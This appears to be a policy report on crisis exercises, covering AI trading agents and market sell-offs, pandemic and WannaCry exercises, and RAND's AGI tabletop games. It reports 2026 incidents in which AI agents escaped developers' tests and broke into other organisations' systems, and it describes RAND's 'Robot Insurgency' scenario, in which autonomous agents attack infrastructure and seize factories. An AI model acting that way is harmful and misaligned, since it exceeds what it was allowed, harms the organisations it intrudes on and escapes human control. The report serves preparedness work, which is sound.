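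Hugging Face was not the only organisation affected. Other developers, including Google, reported their own escapes that summer, and researchers at AI companies thought that hundreds or thousands more might have occurred, according to Johnson. That estimate is speculative, but if it is roughly right, many of the organisations involved never found out about the escapes and so exchanged no information about them.

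The planned G7 and UK exercises could include this situation. In most tabletop exercises, a facilitator gives each player the facts that player is supposed to share. The controllers could instead give a bank the signs of an intrusion and give an AI company a few routine-looking records of its own agent's activity, mixed in with hundreds of others, without telling either company that the signs and the records are connected. The exercise would measure how long the AI company took to realise that it was the one that had to make the call.

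## Testing whether AI trading agents would amplify a market fall

AI trading agents could cause a crisis while doing what their owners want, if enough of them sell at the same moment. This differs from the 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, which nobody had authorised them to do. Researchers have begun to look for the danger of simultaneous selling by replacing human traders with language models. The Bank of England has also run a large exercise with human participants that shows how a market fall spreads, with or without AI.

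### How a fall feeds on itself

The Bank of England warned in 2025 that firms using similar AI models and data are more likely to take similar positions, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. Their models may react to bad news in the same way, so the firms sell together and the price falls. Investors who bought with borrowed money then face margin calls, which are demands for more cash or collateral. Some sell to meet them, which lowers the price further and leads to more margin calls.

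Suppose ten funds use the same AI model, and each sells £160 million of a bond after the model reads an announcement as bad news. Every £1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1.25 per cent, so the funds' £1.6 billion lowers it by 2 per cent. Other investors hold £10 billion of the bond, £8 billion of it bought with loans, and their lenders will lend no more than 80 per cent of the holding's value. After the fall, the holding is worth £9.8 billion and the investors' own stake has dropped from £2 billion to £1.8 billion. With that stake, the lending limit allows them to hold only £9 billion. They have to sell £800 million, which lowers the price by another 1 per cent and forces them to sell about £360 million more. Further rounds of smaller sales follow, and the price ends up nearly 4 per cent lower, almost twice the original fall. If the indebted investors had held £20 billion on the same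 terms, the price would have fallen by about 10 per cent.

In this example, AI matters only at the start. If the ten funds had used different models, and five had bought while five sold, the price would not have moved and nobody would have faced a margin call. The rest of the process long predates AI, and it stops when somebody with cash decides the bond is cheap. The Bank thought AI might also reduce herding by helping firms manage risk and tailor their strategies to individual investors.

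### Fifty firms and a ten-day shock

The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario, launched in June 2023, tested the later steps of this process. About 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses took part. In the scenario, a geopolitical crisis hits markets for ten business days. Yields on UK government bonds (gilts) rise by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield on corporate bonds rises by 1.3 points, and a hedge fund defaults.

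The exercise had two rounds, according to the Bank of England (2024). In the first, the Bank gave firms a daily story and price paths for about 40 market variables, and the firms reported what they would do and why. The Bank added up their answers, scaled them to the whole market and compared what firms expected of one another. For the second round, it made the scenario worse to reflect those answers, with a bigger shock to corporate bonds and tighter borrowing conditions, and asked firms what they would change. This second round distinguishes the exercise from an ordinary stress test, in which a bank's response does not affect the prices it faces.

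Funds, insurers and pension schemes faced about £94 billion of margin calls. They met most of their immediate needs by pledging securities, but many then sold assets to rebuild their reserves. The gilt market only just absorbed the £4.7 billion of sales, which used up 70 per cent of the amount banks were willing to buy without charging more. Selling another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest. In the real gilt crisis of 2022, pension schemes and the funds that hedge their liabilities sold about £38 billion in three weeks.

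The corporate bond market did worse. Banks would take on only about £4 billion of bonds, and about £3 billion of sell orders went unfilled. The Bank called this a "jump to illiquidity". Some investors wanted to buy at the lower prices but needed weeks or months to raise money and study the companies that issued the bonds. The further price falls did not cause significant extra sales, so the Bank did not find the last step of the loop in this market.

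Human participants behaved quite mechanically. Many pension schemes had agreed beforehand which assets their managers would sell, and the managers expected to follow those instructions even as prices fell. Firms also used similar methods to measure risk, which can make them cut risk at the same time. In *The SWES*, a speech about the exercise, Foulger (2024) emphasised that actions that are rational for each firm can be dangerous in combination. AI agents would therefore join a market in which many people already follow similar rules. The agents might even help by buying sooner, if they could study a company's bonds in minutes.

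The exercise also exposed false assumptions. More than half of the fund managers thought they could borrow extra cash against their bonds in a crisis. Over a third of those would have found every participating bank unwilling to lend more to at least one of their funds, which no firm could have discovered by testing itself.

However, the gilt result went out of date quickly. The exercise used firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders in the market for loans against gilts. A year later they were borrowing about £50 billion, and the Bank estimated that a 10 per cent cut in lending to them could cause up to £5 billion of extra gilt sales, more than doubling the total. Firms also only described what they would do, and decision-makers might be more cautious with real money at stake.

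### Language models in the traders' place

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a well-known experiment on herding, using language models as the traders. Cipriani and Guarino published the original in 2009. They had 32 finance professionals in London trade an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader had a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that was right 70 per cent of the time. The traders could also see the price and the earlier trades.

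Hansen and Lee asked four models what they would do on seeing each colour. The researchers define herding as ignoring the signal and following the crowd, as a trader does who would buy on either colour after a run of purchases. Regulators usually use the term more broadly, because they also worry about traders who sell together after all reaching the same conclusion.

The experiment had two main settings. In one, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so it always pays to act on the signal. In the other, the market maker who sets the price doubts that there is any news, so the price adjusts slowly. After several purchases, the asset can then be a bargain even for a trader with a bad signal, so following the crowd pays. The table uses the fuller results in Hansen and Lee (2026), a revised version of the paper. The remaining decisions were mostly to trade on only one of the colours or not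 to trade.

| Traders | Followed the signal on both colours | Followed the crowd | Traded against the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, price adjusts fully | 46% | 5% | 9% |
| Models, price adjusts fully | 61% | 0% | 9% |
| Professionals, price adjusts slowly | 51% | 6% | 2% |
| Models, price adjusts slowly | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Models told when herding pays, price adjusts slowly | 19% | 47% | 7% |

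Hansen and Lee call a decision "rational" if it follows the signal on both colours, but this is not always the most profitable choice. In one round, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 on a good (white) signal and 30 on a bad (blue) one, so it would have bought on white and sold on blue. Those values ignore the earlier trades. Taking the trades into account raises the values to 96 and 83, so buying was the better choice on either colour. More than a third of the models' decisions in this setting offered a chance to do better by disregarding the signal, and the models missed all of them.

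The same mistake led some models to trade against the crowd. After a run of sales, with the price at 15.52, one agent would have bought even on a bad signal because it still valued the asset at 30. In a real sell-off, such a buyer would steady the market if the sellers were wrong, but lose money if they were right.

The models herded once the researchers told them when herding would be profitable, and their average earnings rose about fourfold, from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would want those profits, so models in commercial use may not remain reluctant to herd. But the researchers had effectively given the models the answer, which no real firm can do.

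Hansen and Lee then simulated 100 rounds of trading based on these results. With the profit-seeking models, the price typically reached the asset's true value faster than with human traders. The rare exceptions matter more for a stress test. In those cases, a wrong signal led the models to copy one another, which left the price almost as far from the true value as it could be.

Unfamiliar information also caused herding. When the researchers used green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals 98.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the colours, the figure fell to 51 per cent, and a quarter of decisions were errors, such as selling on good news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all of the errors, Meta's Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd, and the more advanced Claude 3.7 was unaffected. Better models may therefore be less prone to this problem. But news may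 lose its usual meaning in a real crisis, and several copies of a model could misread it in the same way.

### When everyone has the same signal

The experiment gave each trader a separate signal. In *AI and Financial Stability*, a discussion of the paper at a conference with the Dallas Fed, Liu asked what would count as private information for an AI, since almost everything available to it is public. This is the most serious difficulty in applying the results to real markets. If ten traders have independent signals that are each right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that at least seven are wrong together is about 1 per cent. If all ten rely on one such signal, the chance that all are wrong is 30 per cent. Agents that follow their own analysis would then all sell together without imitating one another. Hansen and Lee acknowledge the danger of many firms using similar models but did not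 test it.

Other experiments suggest that language models behave alike. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) put them in a type of market where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept prices near the asset's true value, but they finished with more similar portfolios than people do. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) also found less variety among models than among people, in markets where each forecast affected the next price. A market of similar traders may stay calm as long as their shared view is right.

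Models may also follow a majority when they have no other information. PsyPost describes an experiment in which groups of GPT, Claude and Llama models tended to adopt the most popular opinion around them. According to ScienceAlert, the choice had no correct answer, reward or practical consequence. This is compatible with Hansen and Lee's result, because their models had a signal to follow. An agent in a crisis may fall between these two cases, with some information but little confidence in it.

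Newer work is less reassuring about bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market with AI traders will produce a bubble, and that models that try to maximise earnings may make prices more volatile. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders, like many people, tend to sell investments that have risen since they bought them, and that this tendency remains after accounting for the traders' own price forecasts. AI traders may therefore share some human biases but vary less than people do.

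### Simulated bank runs

A group of AI agents can also do damage when none of them makes a mistake or imitates another. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) gave 15 AI depositors money in a bank that would survive if enough of them kept it there. In each of 12 rounds, the depositors could stay or withdraw. The bank paid the first withdrawals from its cash, then had to sell assets at a discount, which weakened it and gave the remaining depositors more reason to leave.

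The bank failed in 77 per cent of the basic runs. It failed every time with four of the seven models tested, although nobody had instructed the models to cause trouble. In a similar game, in which eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower, 83 per cent of runs ended in default. Withdrawing is a sensible way to protect yourself if you expect others to withdraw, so these agents did not need to copy one another to cause a crisis. A test that checks only for imitation would miss this kind of crisis.

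The failure rate is not a forecast, because Fu and colleagues deliberately set the bank's finances at a level where the bank could either survive or fail, and ran only five games per model in each condition. Copies of a single model played all the depositors in each game, so the experiment does not show how a mixture of models would behave or whether people would do better.

The way agents chose may also have made runs more likely. In each round, each depositor reported a probability of withdrawing, and the computer used it to decide at random whether the depositor withdrew. A depositor who reported 10 per cent in every round would have a 72 per cent chance of withdrawing at some point in the game, whereas a person with the same mild doubt might never act on it.

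The comparison between remedies is more useful, since the same limitations apply to all the games. When depositors could form a coalition and bind themselves to stay, the failure rate fell to 26 per cent. Letting the bank pay depositors to stay also helped, but left the bank hardly better off. For the lenders, an unpaid agreement proposed by the borrower worked best. In all the successful cases, many agents committed early, before withdrawals sped up. Banks and regulators would need to have such an agreement ready before a real crisis.

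### What the simulations leave out

Most of these experiments contain only part of the feedback loop. Hansen and Lee's traders buy or sell one unit at a time, with no lenders to demand more collateral. The bank in Fu and colleagues' experiment can be forced to sell assets, but there are no outside investors who might buy them cheaply. The Bank of England's exercise included lenders, forced sellers and possible buyers, but people, not AI agents, gave all the responses. None of the three shows what happens when AI agents trade in a market with all these parts.

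The models also have no money or job at stake. Hansen and Lee told them that each unit of the experiment's currency was worth £1 million, then that it was worth nothing, and the models' choices barely changed. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but a real trader may lose a bonus or a job, and a firm may override its agent after losses. Results can also depend on the wording of the instructions. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that telling models to make rational decisions reduced their biases, so two banks that instruct the same model differently could get different behaviour from it.

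*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under strain, which is what regulators most want to know. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by running the same agents through a calm market and a falling one. They should also repeat the older experiments, because the models Hansen and Lee used were several generations old by late 2026 and the professionals they compared them with had traded before 2009.

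The evidence so far suggests that language models tend to act alike, which can be enough to amplify a market fall in a fragile system. They do not seem especially prone to copying other traders when they have independent information.

### The Bank of England's work on AI and markets

The Bank and its foreign counterparts are working on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would act alike and make a sell-off worse. Breeden told the Treasury Committee that this work could also explore remedies, such as making agents' goals take account of public policy. A fund has little reason to adopt such a goal alone, because its agent might keep falling bonds while its rivals' agents sold. The remedy would probably work only if regulators required it of everyone.

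Breeden said the Bank's separate analysis of AI investment and adoption would help its stress tests, including the system-wide ones, cover a wide range of plausible outcomes. One danger is a sharp fall in the prices of AI companies, which would do more damage as they borrow more to build data centres. Another is a fall in the value of businesses that AI might replace. Fears of this contributed to a sell-off in software shares in early 2026 and to concern about private loans to software companies.

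Breeden told a European Central Bank forum that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. By the summer the Bank was also researching "kill switches" for AI agents, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A switch would help if an agent were selling by mistake. But if every firm's switch triggered at the same price, the switches would be another shared rule and might remove buyers as well as sellers.

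Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, which brings together officials and outside experts, cautioned against trying to forecast specific outcomes and preferred war games that explore how the system might fail (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They also discussed whether AI tools might influence many customers at once. Fu and colleagues' game would look more realistic if millions of savers asked similar assistants whether their bank was safe.

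In October 2026 the Bank had still not decided whether its next system-wide exercise would be about AI. Claims Journal reports that the current exercise will not finish until 2027 and that officials' concerns about AI have widened since it began.

To test AI traders, the Bank would have to change its method. The 2024 exercise relied on managers to explain what they would do over ten days, and they may not know what an AI agent would do in ten minutes. Firms could instead run their agents on the Bank's scenario and submit the resulting orders. The Bank could then recalculate prices and repeat the process hundreds of times instead of twice. It should also ask which underlying model each agent uses, because 50 firms might rely on only three or four.

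## Health exercises compared with the crises that followed: Covid-19 and WannaCry

Health exercises can be compared with the real crises that followed, which is not yet possible for simulated sell-offs by AI traders. The British and American governments rehearsed pandemics between 2016 and 2019, then faced Covid-19. England's National Health Service (NHS) had a plan for a cyber attack but had never tested it locally when the WannaCry virus struck in 2017. Officials recorded most of their findings before the pandemic, so hindsight did not shape the wording, although it may affect which findings people remember.

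### Exercise Cygnus: a flu pandemic in its seventh week

More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020). They worked from their usual desks and communicated by email, telephone and real-time meetings. Four simulated sessions of COBR, the government's crisis committee, set the timetable, and ministers chaired two of them. Eight people playing journalists rang press officers and wrote stories for an imitation news site. The players came from 13 government departments, health bodies, prisons and eight local resilience forums, the disaster-planning partnerships of councils, emergency services and other local bodies.

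In the scenario, the UK is in the seventh week of its response to a new influenza virus. A vaccine has been ordered but has not arrived, up to half the population may fall ill, and between 200,000 and 400,000 people may die. The players had to find hospital beds, carers and mortuary space, but they could not practise stopping the outbreak because it was already too far advanced.

The national pandemic strategy of 2011 had the same gap. It assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5 per cent of those would die without effective treatment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) calculates that this would mean up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. If testing and isolation cut the share who fell ill from half to a tenth, deaths would drop to 167,500, whereas better mortuary planning would not change the total. Yet the strategy aimed to "cope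 with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, with little thought given to preventing them.

Public Health England concluded that the UK's command structures were sound but that its plans and resources were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The NHS intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care homes could take them and could not count the available places because private companies ran many of the homes. Reports from the eight forums ranged from "under control" to "near catastrophic", so the centre struggled to form a single picture of the situation. During the exercise, one of Public Health England's messages to the imaginary public said that the UK was well prepared.

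### Exercise Alice: a coronavirus in three hospitals

Eight months before Cygnus, a much smaller exercise had simulated a disease more like the one that arrived in 2020. South Korea had just had an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. England's chief medical officer, Davies (2016), therefore commissioned a one-day tabletop exercise on how the health system would handle a MERS outbreak. In the scenario, three travellers return from Saudi Arabia with flu-like symptoms and go to three different hospitals. By the afternoon session, there are 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts.

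The 32 participants in Exercise Alice agreed about command, treatment and infection control. They disagreed most about isolation, according to Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016). Some thought enforced quarantine was impractical and preferred to ask people to stay at home. Others mentioned South Korea's use of hotels, but nobody was sure that the law allowed officials to hold people there. The group left the question open and asked for a plan that would weigh the evidence and costs of each option.

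That plan was one of 12 actions. The others included a procedure for taking samples in the community, a live database of contacts, and a briefing paper on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people. All 21 people who returned feedback forms agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim. But in the final list of actions, the column for who would carry out each one is blank.

UKHSA (2023), the agency that replaced Public Health England (PHE), later explained that some of the actions were outside PHE's remit, and pointed to PHE's published guidance on MERS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that allocating the actions was the health department's job. The department's top civil servant told the Inquiry that officials had partially pursued some of them. They never completed the paper on South Korea or the quarantine plan.

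### Crimson Contagion: three months' notice

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran its Crimson Contagion exercises from January to August 2019. It began with its own staff, added Chicago and Illinois in April and other federal agencies in May, and finished with a four-day exercise, according to the City of Chicago (2019). By then the series covered 12 states, as IEM's *Pandemic Data for HHS’s Crimson Contagion Exercise* describes. In the scenario, the H7N9 bird flu virus spread steadily between people. It was expected to make 110 million Americans ill and kill 586,000, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

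Federal agencies argued about who was in charge, and hospitals struggled to find out what equipment the government had in stock. The organisers traced part of the confusion to the written plans, which did not explain how the federal government would organise itself when HHS was the lead agency. They also found too little money earmarked for a severe pandemic, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* (2020). However, a shared conference line helped federal agencies coordinate their public messages, according to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019).

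The draft report dates from October 2019, three months before the United States confirmed its first Covid-19 case in January 2020. A government can settle who leads in that time, but it cannot build up a large stockpile or a network of laboratories. It is unfair to judge the American failure to act by the same standard as the British one, because the UK had more than three years to act after Cygnus.

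### Foreseen, neglected or left out

| What participants found | Done by January 2020? | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnus: ministers might need emergency legislation | Yes, in draft | Parliament quickly passed a bill based on the draft |
| Cygnus: social care might not cope with patients from hospitals | No | Hospitals moved patients into care homes to free beds |
| Alice: staff need enough suitable protective equipment | Partly | National stocks lasted, but some places ran short |
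| Alice: England needs a plan for quarantine and self-isolation | No | Ministers had to make the policy during the emergency |
| Alice: officials should study South Korea's response | No | The health department said in September that this would have helped |
| Crimson Contagion: plans are unclear about how HHS would lead | Little time to act | The White House gave the lead to the disaster agency, FEMA, in March |
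| No British exercise: lockdowns, mass testing, mass contact tracing | No plan to test | The government built its systems from scratch |

In the last row, the exercise scenarios did not match the crisis that followed. In most of the other rows, officials identified the problem but did not finish fixing it. More varied scenarios would help with the first kind of failure, but in the second they would only have added to the unfinished work.

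The Inquiry noted that the two British exercises would have been far more useful together. Alice covered isolation and contact tracing for only 50 patients, while Cygnus covered a national emergency but not how to contain it. Nobody in the health department or Public Health England combined them to ask how the UK might slow a new disease that was spreading everywhere. Somebody could have asked this at the end of either exercise without designing a new one.

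A method that works for 50 patients can fail for thousands. Alice's scenario had 13 contacts for each case. At that rate, 5,000 new cases a day would produce 65,000 contacts a day, but Public Health England had planned for outbreaks of a few hundred cases. England's special centres for dangerous airborne diseases normally had eight beds in total, too few even for Alice's 50 patients.

Alice's designers also assumed that the hospitals would admit the first three patients and suspect MERS once staff knew where the patients had been. A live drill can test this kind of assumption. In a more recent one, actors with make-up and fake symptoms walked into 73 health facilities, and 40 per cent of the facilities failed, according to *Patient-zero Drill Put Health Facilities to the Test* (LampLighter, 2026), which summarises an Ars Technica article. The result suggests that exercises should not take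 the first diagnosis for granted, although it doesn't show how English hospitals would have done in 2016.

### Why the work stopped

The ideas missing from Cygnus came up soon afterwards, in February 2017, when a committee of ministers agreed that the government should plan for several kinds of pandemic, look at more radical ways to control transmission, and consider asking people without essential jobs to stay at home. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then drew up a work plan that included none of the three.

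The ministers' committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for the UK to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. DHSC's *About Exercise Cygnus* states that the government accepted every recommendation and that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward". Both statements can be true, because work can be taken forward without being finished. The Inquiry complained about this use of euphemism.

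Brexit explains only part of the delay. A senior official warned in August 2017 that the health department was committing too few people to the programme, and the original deadline of early 2018 passed before the no-deal work peaked. Two former ministers argued that the Brexit preparations had also helped, because the government recruited about 15,000 staff whom it could redeploy and learned more about medical supply chains. Their argument is reasonable for staff and medicines, but the preparations did not produce a testing system or more places in social care.

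The need for an emergency bill was one of the lessons that officials did act on. According to PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic*, the bill formed the basis of the law that Parliament rushed through in March 2020. A small group of lawyers can draft a bill, whereas expanding social care takes money and staff across the country. As in finance, the exercise led more readily to documents than to expensive new capacity.

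Secrecy made it harder for others to prepare. Private care home providers ran many of the homes that would have to take the patients, but they could not learn from Cygnus. The body that represents English councils obtained the Cygnus report only through a court case in 2020, and did not hear of Alice until 2022. Leigh Day's *Coronavirus simulation report Exercise Alice among seven released after campaign* (2021) recounts the NHS doctor's legal campaign that had forced the Alice report's release a year earlier. PoliticsHome quoted an unnamed former senior government source as saying that making Cygnus public "would terrify people". Perhaps it would have, but the government could have briefed councils and care companies without publishing anything.

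Officials also forgot Alice, an earlier exercise on MERS. A critic quoted in BBC's *Coronavirus* said the government's scientific advisers seemed not to have discussed it in January or February 2020. Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer in 2020, is listed as a participant in the exercise.

### Exercise Pegasus and the Inquiry's timetable

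The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering a pandemic from the first outbreak through several waves over a number of years. It wanted outside experts to challenge the design. It also said governments should publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, an action plan stating who will do what, which is the information missing from Alice's blank column.

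Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was the first big test of whether the government had learned from this. Players dealt with the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island on three days spread over six weeks, according to the parliamentary record on Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that every government department took part.

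The design corrects two of Cygnus's main faults. Players had to try to contain the disease before coping with its effects, and the disease was neither influenza nor a repeat of Covid-19. Ministers said the lessons would apply to many diseases. They should be careful with this claim, since the 2011 flu strategy was also expected to be adaptable to other pandemics.

Follow-up has been faster this time. The government used early findings from Pegasus in DHSC's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which in 2026 replaced the 2011 strategy. Public Health England had suggested reviewing the 2011 strategy after Cygnus, almost a decade earlier. But according to Parallel Parliament (2026), the full report on Pegasus was not due until winter 2026, after a further phase on recovery that the government had planned for the summer. The Inquiry's deadline would have been the end of January 2026, counting from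 the last of the three days in 2025. A winter report would be late even counting from the end of the summer.

Some old problems also remained. Before Pegasus, 17 local resilience forums took part in a tabletop exercise called Solaris and complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. The organisers planned to use this feedback in designing Pegasus, which would improve the exercise, but the guidance itself would still need fixing.

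### WannaCry: a plan that nobody had tried locally

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts files and demands payment to release them. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). It did not specifically target the NHS, but it was the largest cyber attack the NHS had suffered. NHS trusts run hospitals and other services, and the auditors first counted 81 of England's 236 trusts as disrupted, according to Tripwire's summary, *WannaCry affected 34% of NHS trusts in England, investigation finds*. The attack also infected 603 other NHS organisations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices. Hern (2017) reported that five hospitals diverted ambulances and that the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,500 appointments.

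The health department had a plan assigning roles in a cyber attack, but had not tested it locally. The National Audit Office found that when the attack came, it was not immediately clear who should lead the response, and organisations had trouble communicating. More than half of the disrupted trusts had no infection. Many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Banks faced the same difficult choice about whether to disconnect in the Bank of England's 2024 test. A facilitator could have exposed these problems in an afternoon by asking a few trusts who would give the order to disconnect.

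A tabletop exercise would not have updated any computers, though. The auditors called the attack relatively unsophisticated and concluded that basic IT security could have prevented the damage. As with Alice, officials knew about the danger but had not yet dealt with it. The department had received a warning about cyber attacks a year earlier and had begun some work, but it did not formally reply in writing until July 2017, two months after WannaCry.

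The NHS was also lucky, because a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that evening and stopped the program from locking more devices. Planners who treat WannaCry as their severe case therefore assume that an outsider will stop the attack within hours. A better exercise would leave out the kill switch and continue through the following week.

Later exercises have used harsher scenarios. In 2022 the EU's cybersecurity agency focused its Cyber Europe exercise on health care and included manipulated laboratory results as well as attacks on hospital networks. A false result may be more dangerous than a missing one, because it may lead a doctor to give the wrong treatment instead of waiting or repeating the test.

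### Does hindsight choose the prophets?

A government that rehearses enough crises will eventually seem to have predicted one, as happened with the US Navy's many games before the war with Japan. The 586,000 American deaths in the Crimson Contagion exercise are a misleading match for Covid-19. Recorded deaths reached that number in the spring of 2021, but the exercise was about a different virus, and the real total later passed one million.

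People also tend to forget the findings that turned out not to matter. Two of the 22 lessons from Cygnus concerned the supply of flu antivirals, which were no use against Covid-19. Others were too general to be wrong, such as the advice that training should follow best practice.

Hindsight can also make a vague finding look more precise. The Inquiry describes one action from Exercise Alice as developing a diagnostic test, with a plan to scale up capacity. The original wording was a "serology assay", which normally detects antibodies from a past infection, whereas mass testing in 2020 mainly looked for the virus itself. Participants discussed scaling up diagnostic tools more generally, but they did not foresee the testing programme the UK would need.

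Findings that recur across diseases are much harder to dismiss. A SARS exercise in June 2003 had already drawn attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare NHS capacity and care homes. Alice raised several of these again for MERS, and Cygnus raised others for influenza. Preparing for them did not depend on guessing the next virus, and a virus designed with AI, a scenario RAND has used, would require the same preparations. Governments could reasonably fund these first.

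It is less certain how much this would have helped in 2020. The Inquiry concluded that the UK would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its exercises, and pointed to South Korea, which expanded its laboratories and isolation beds after MERS and quickly identified its first Covid-19 cases. South Korea's experience supports the measures but is weaker evidence for exercises, because it acted after a real outbreak. British officials had much of the same information from a tabletop exercise and did far less with it. An imagined crisis may be less persuasive than a real one, though two countries are too few to prove it. That possibility is a good reason to assign each action to a named person before the participants leave.

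## RAND's exercises on AI crises: rogue agents, an AI-designed virus and a misused national model

Governments preparing for a national crisis caused by AI have only smaller incidents to study, such as the AI agents that escaped from their developers' tests in the summer of 2026. Before Covid-19, pandemic planners could study SARS, MERS and several influenza outbreaks. RAND, the US research institute that ran political games in the 1950s, tries to make up for the lack of AI precedents with short exercises in which officials and experts respond to invented crises. In three of them, players faced AI agents that nobody controlled, a virus generated with AI, and a government-backed model that criminals were using for cyber attacks.

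### The "Day After" format

RAND developed the format in the early 1990s and first used it to study nuclear proliferation. According to *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), an essay critical of such exercises, the name comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND then applied the format to cyber attacks. For *Strategic Information Warfare*, senior officials and people from the telecommunications industry played through a conflict with Iran six times in five months, and RAND revised the exercise as it went along.

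The current series, Infinite Potential, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many people define as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. Girven, one of the organisers, says RAND had run nine AGI scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says it has now run hundreds of sessions.

A session lasts about two hours and requires no preparation, so busy officials can attend and RAND can repeat the exercise with many groups. Players usually act as ministers or as senior members of the US National Security Council, who advise the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. Players represent their roles' interests without imitating real people, so someone playing the treasury secretary argues for the Treasury's interests but does not impersonate any actual secretary.

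In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss what they want to achieve, consider options that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action. By the second turn the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. The facilitator then asks what they think of their first recommendations. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it or limited the damage.

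RAND sometimes calls these sessions games, but they are closer to tabletop exercises because the organisers write the second turn in advance. Every group faces nearly the same events, so the runs are easier to compare. But players never find out whether their advice would have worked. For example, if a group shuts down half the country's networks in the first turn, the attackers will still be everywhere in the second.

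RAND analysts who watched the sessions compare the notes from all the runs and list the main issues and the missing capabilities and plans (playbooks). They also include needs that players only implied. If a group argues for ten minutes about which robots it can switch off, the analysts might list both an inventory of robots and a way to stop them as missing. Implied needs depend more on the analysts' interpretation than stated ones do.

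### Robot Insurgency: an attack of unknown origin

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. In the first turn, an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the US government does not know who is responsible.

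A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they blamed, Smith and colleagues found.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
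|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt further moves, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

A government that mobilises against China can't easily ask for its help in the same week, so a wrong guess could do more harm than a short delay. Suppose the attack will do 100 units of damage and the right response would prevent 60 of them. The president thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China is responsible, and mobilising against an innocent China would add 80 units. On average, mobilising at once would then add ten units of damage, while a purely defensive measure would prevent 20 whoever the attacker is. If the president knew for certain who was responsible, the right response would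 prevent 60.

The players reached similar conclusions without doing the calculations. They looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever had attacked. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted the government to be able to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. But when they feared another attack and were unsure what would come next, they favoured more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

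Real cases since then suggest that the worry about attribution was justified. In July 2026 Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, but not whose agent it was. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Tracing such an attack to China does not establish that the Chinese state ordered it. RAND's players had an easier task because the second briefing gave them the correct attribution, whereas real ministers may have to act on one that later turns out to be wrong.

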